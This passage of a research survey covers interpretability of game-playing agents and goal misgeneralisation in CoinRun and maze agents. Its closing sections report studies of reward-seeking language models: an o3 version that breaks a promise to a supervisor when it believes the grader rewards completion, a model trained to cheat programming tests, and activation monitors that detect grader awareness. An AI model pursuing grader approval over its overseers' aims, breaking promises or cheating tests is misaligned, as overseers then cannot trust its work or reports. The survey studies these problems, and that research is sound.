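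Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a good average fit is not enough, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary inputs. They tested replacements for five families of small language models by rewording sentences without changing their meaning and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. On average, swapping one word for a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14, depending on the model and the type of replacement.

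They also proposed a formal standard. If $M$ is the original feed-forward part and $T$ the transcoder that replaces it, the replacement is faithful to within $\delta$ over a set of inputs $X$ if

$$\lVert M(x) - T(x) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

The left-hand side is the largest difference in any single output number. Searching for bad inputs gives a lower limit on the smallest $\delta$ that works, and a mathematical proof gives an upper limit. For the language model GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements are less faithful there. Training a replacement with the proof in mind lowered the upper limit by about 90 per cent in one layer. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features.

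Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21 per cent of the single-word substitutions. If the model's own computation changes, a faithful replacement should change too.

These results don't transfer directly to chess, because chess positions have no synonyms. Moving one pawn can change the best move, in which case the active features should change too. A comparable test would use pairs of positions that differ in an irrelevant detail but have the same best move and evaluation. The criticism also applies more to the labels than to the interventions. Lin and colleagues removed the pawn feature by subtracting its contribution from Leela's own activations and letting Leela compute the rest. The jump to 90.6 per cent is therefore Leela's own response to the change, even if the feature is mislabelled.

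### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches, so training directly pushed it to imitate them. Researchers have also found look-ahead in networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without any search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. One of these networks has three layers, which it runs three times before each action, and it stores its memory in grids that match the board.

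Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately.

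To test whether the plans affect the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its memory to represent the long route instead, and counted how often the agent solved the level that way. They altered the represented path of either the agent or a box, and compared the results with those from alterations in random directions.

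| Layer altered | Agent's path | Random | Box's path | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each path type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that the stored routes guide the agent. The evidence that the agent evaluates these routes is less systematic, consisting mainly of examples in which an appealing route runs into an obstacle and a different one replaces it.

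*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds these routes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, 59 of which represent paths. A high number on a square in one of these 59 grids means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

The network builds paths from both ends, starting at each box and each target, and its weights extend them about one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

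Clearing the stored values in the 59 path grids at every step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 grids cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of grids doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing 37 random path grids still cut the share by 41.3 per cent. Overwriting the path grids also redirected the agent in 88.1 per cent of attempts.

This account also predicts what the network will do in new situations. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its paths faded on larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. They also worked out that it chooses short routes only because a short path connects a box to its target sooner, and used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The main analysis covers one network, but they found the same mechanisms in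 four others they trained separately.

### How much of play this explains

How often look-ahead decides Leela's moves in ordinary games is unknown. Jenner and colleagues selected the 22,500 chess puzzles, 2.5 per cent of their original collection, after discarding most of the others because a weaker network could solve them. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead. Within the selected puzzles, the best-understood connection, the single weight in L12H12, has a large effect in only slightly more than a tenth. Lin and colleagues traced one position in detail and a few others more briefly.

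The Sokoban account is far more complete, but 21 of the 96 grids still have no label. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the network does not have to anticipate replies.

Most of these results also concern the move the network prefers before any search. In the forgotten puzzles, that preference differed from the engine's move 99 per cent of the time once the engine could examine 2,048 positions. Search can correct a policy in this way if the value head recognises good positions, but it helps much less when the value head is wrong, as in KataGo's misjudgement of rings. To explain such a failure, researchers would have to trace the evaluation of positions in as much detail as the Leela studies traced the choice of moves.

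## Finding out what goal an agent has learned

The studies of Leela and Sokoban traced how networks work towards goals that the researchers already knew, but sometimes the goal is in doubt. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns full reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal, and people may not notice until it meets a new situation. Researchers would like to detect this sooner, either by inspecting the network or by building situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

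### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

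This counts as goal misgeneralisation because the agents kept their skills in the new levels. An agent that fell into the first pit would have a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

An agent that runs to the right also hits some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects can overstate how far it has learned to seek them. In a similar experiment, the paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent that did not seek the coin. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

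Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably, and a larger share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety in training. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues greatly enlarged the area where the cheese could appear.

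### Why the reward record can't separate the goals

Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end of the level. In training the coin is always at the end, so both give the same reward at the same step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, an agent that finishes in 300 steps has a return of about 7.4 under either function. The learning algorithm would therefore make the same changes to the network in both cases, and a researcher would see the same numbers in the log.

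The reward record changes the odds between the two goals by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{the agent seeks the coin})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{the agent seeks the end})}$$

If both kinds of agent are equally good at finishing levels, this factor is 1, and more levels will not change it. The goal the agent learns then depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn than moving to the coin.

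When the coin is placed at random in some levels, running right no longer earns as much as getting the coin, but the difference in average reward is small. If 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin and running right still hits 55 per cent of those coins, an agent that only runs right earns an average of 9.91 points per level before discounting, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. That difference would be hard to see on a learning curve, even though moving the coin in this many levels greatly improved what the agents learned.

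The CoinRun agents made a mistake by running right, even though this fitted everything they had experienced, because the reward function rewards reaching the coin wherever it is and so defines success in the new levels too. It is less clear that the agent made a mistake in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which it learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines.

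### Tests that separate candidate goals

Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't seeking it, but they could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's *critic*, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The network's two outputs therefore relied on different substitutes for the coin. Saliency maps were less informative, because they highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin and left open whether the coin also mattered.

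Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one without relying on an observer's impression. They compared two explanations of a path $\tau$. Either the agent is heading for some goal $R$, or it is a *device* $d$ that reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

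Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and an average $p_{\text{agt}}$ above $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a grid of 400 squares, the method calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and a probability of 0.07 for a mostly random path. The researchers could list every possible goal because each was a square on the grid. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

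### Reading and editing a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed the internals of a CoinRun network whose training levels also had the coin at the end. They combined the channels of a middle layer into a few features, then examined which objects each feature responded to and how it affected the network's prediction of success. Some features responded to buzzsaws, enemies or coins.

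To check these labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one hazard at a time. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
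| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the intended effects and few others. But making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues also found that the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Its predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. This was too brief to affect what the agent did, so the error did not show in its play.

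A feature that detects coins and raises the predicted reward is consistent with the agent pursuing either the coin or the end of the level, because in these levels a coin on the screen also means that the end is near. The edits show which hazards the agent avoids, but they don't show what it is trying to reach.

Inspecting a network's features may also work worst where its goal is most in doubt. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether the features made sense. On average they accepted 20 per cent of the features after training on 100 levels and 84 per cent after training on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and for one network, one researcher accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues propose that understandable features tend to arise only where training is varied, but call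 this highly unproven. If they are right, a network that has only seen the coin at the end of the level may have no clear, separate features for getting the coin and reaching the end.

### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. During its training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.

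The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to seek the corner. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of cases. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations at the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues tested these channels by activation patching, replacing their activations with those from other mazes. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

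The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, raising the average probability of each step along the direct path to the target from 0.647 to 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

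These interventions are good evidence that the channels help direct the mouse. But the researchers already knew both candidate goals, because Langosco and colleagues had moved the cheese and watched what the mouse did. The researchers found the channels by looking for activations that followed the cheese. They traced the intended goal, so how the network steers the mouse to the corner remains unexplained.

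### Does a language model work for its grader?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can learn the goal of satisfying the *grader*, the program that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that shares their aims. Scoring behaviour with the original reward exposes the CoinRun agent once the coin has moved, but it would not expose a reward-seeker.

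The researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore created a conflict between what the grader wants and what other people want. They further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because stating the conflict in a prompt is unreliable, as a model may recognise the test and choose the answer that looks best.

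The documents had to describe both sides. In preliminary experiments where they described only one, models often inferred that everyone else shared that side's preference, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have done so to please users.

In one test, a model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran the test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

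| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The grader's influence also rose on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

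Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its behaviour shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

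The rise during training may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported no such rise in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training history, so the result doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it does mean that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks doesn't always produce the effect.

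### When variety favours the wrong goal

More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it may encourage reward-seeking. In the simple mathematical model used in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations that have so far mostly been argued in words.

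Training on a wider variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking. Suppose 10,000 training steps are divided equally among the tasks. A habit that helps on only one task can be reinforced in 1,000 steps if there are 10 tasks, but in only 10 steps if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help on every task, so it could be reinforced in all 10,000 steps in both cases.

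The CoinRun result is consistent with this. Moving the coin away from the end of the level lets training penalise an agent that only runs right. Adding more tasks doesn't separate reward from the grader's approval, because the grader supplies the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader will approve of.

### What researchers have to know first

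All of these methods need some idea of what to look for.

| Method | What researchers need in advance |
|---|---|
| Moving the coin or opening the wall | Candidate goals, and a game they can change |
| Comparing agents with devices | A list of possible goals and their prior probabilities |
| Editing CoinRun features | Access to the network, and features that people can recognise |
| Steering the maze agent | Access to the network, and an object whose location they can track |
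| Instilling opposite beliefs | The ability to retrain the model, and a list of parties it might serve |

In CoinRun and the maze, researchers changed the game, watched the agent play, and found that it had learned the wrong goal. Later inspection of the networks explained part of the behaviour. Similarly, researchers looked for the error inside KataGo's network only after an adversary had won by capturing rings. Inspection did reveal the imaginary coin and the critic's preference for the wall, which had not been visible in the agents' play, but these were errors in prediction and neither agent was exploiting them.

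Language models offer a closer case. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Someone reading only the models' output would have missed this awareness. But awareness of a grader is not itself an exploit, and Anthropic was already looking for it.
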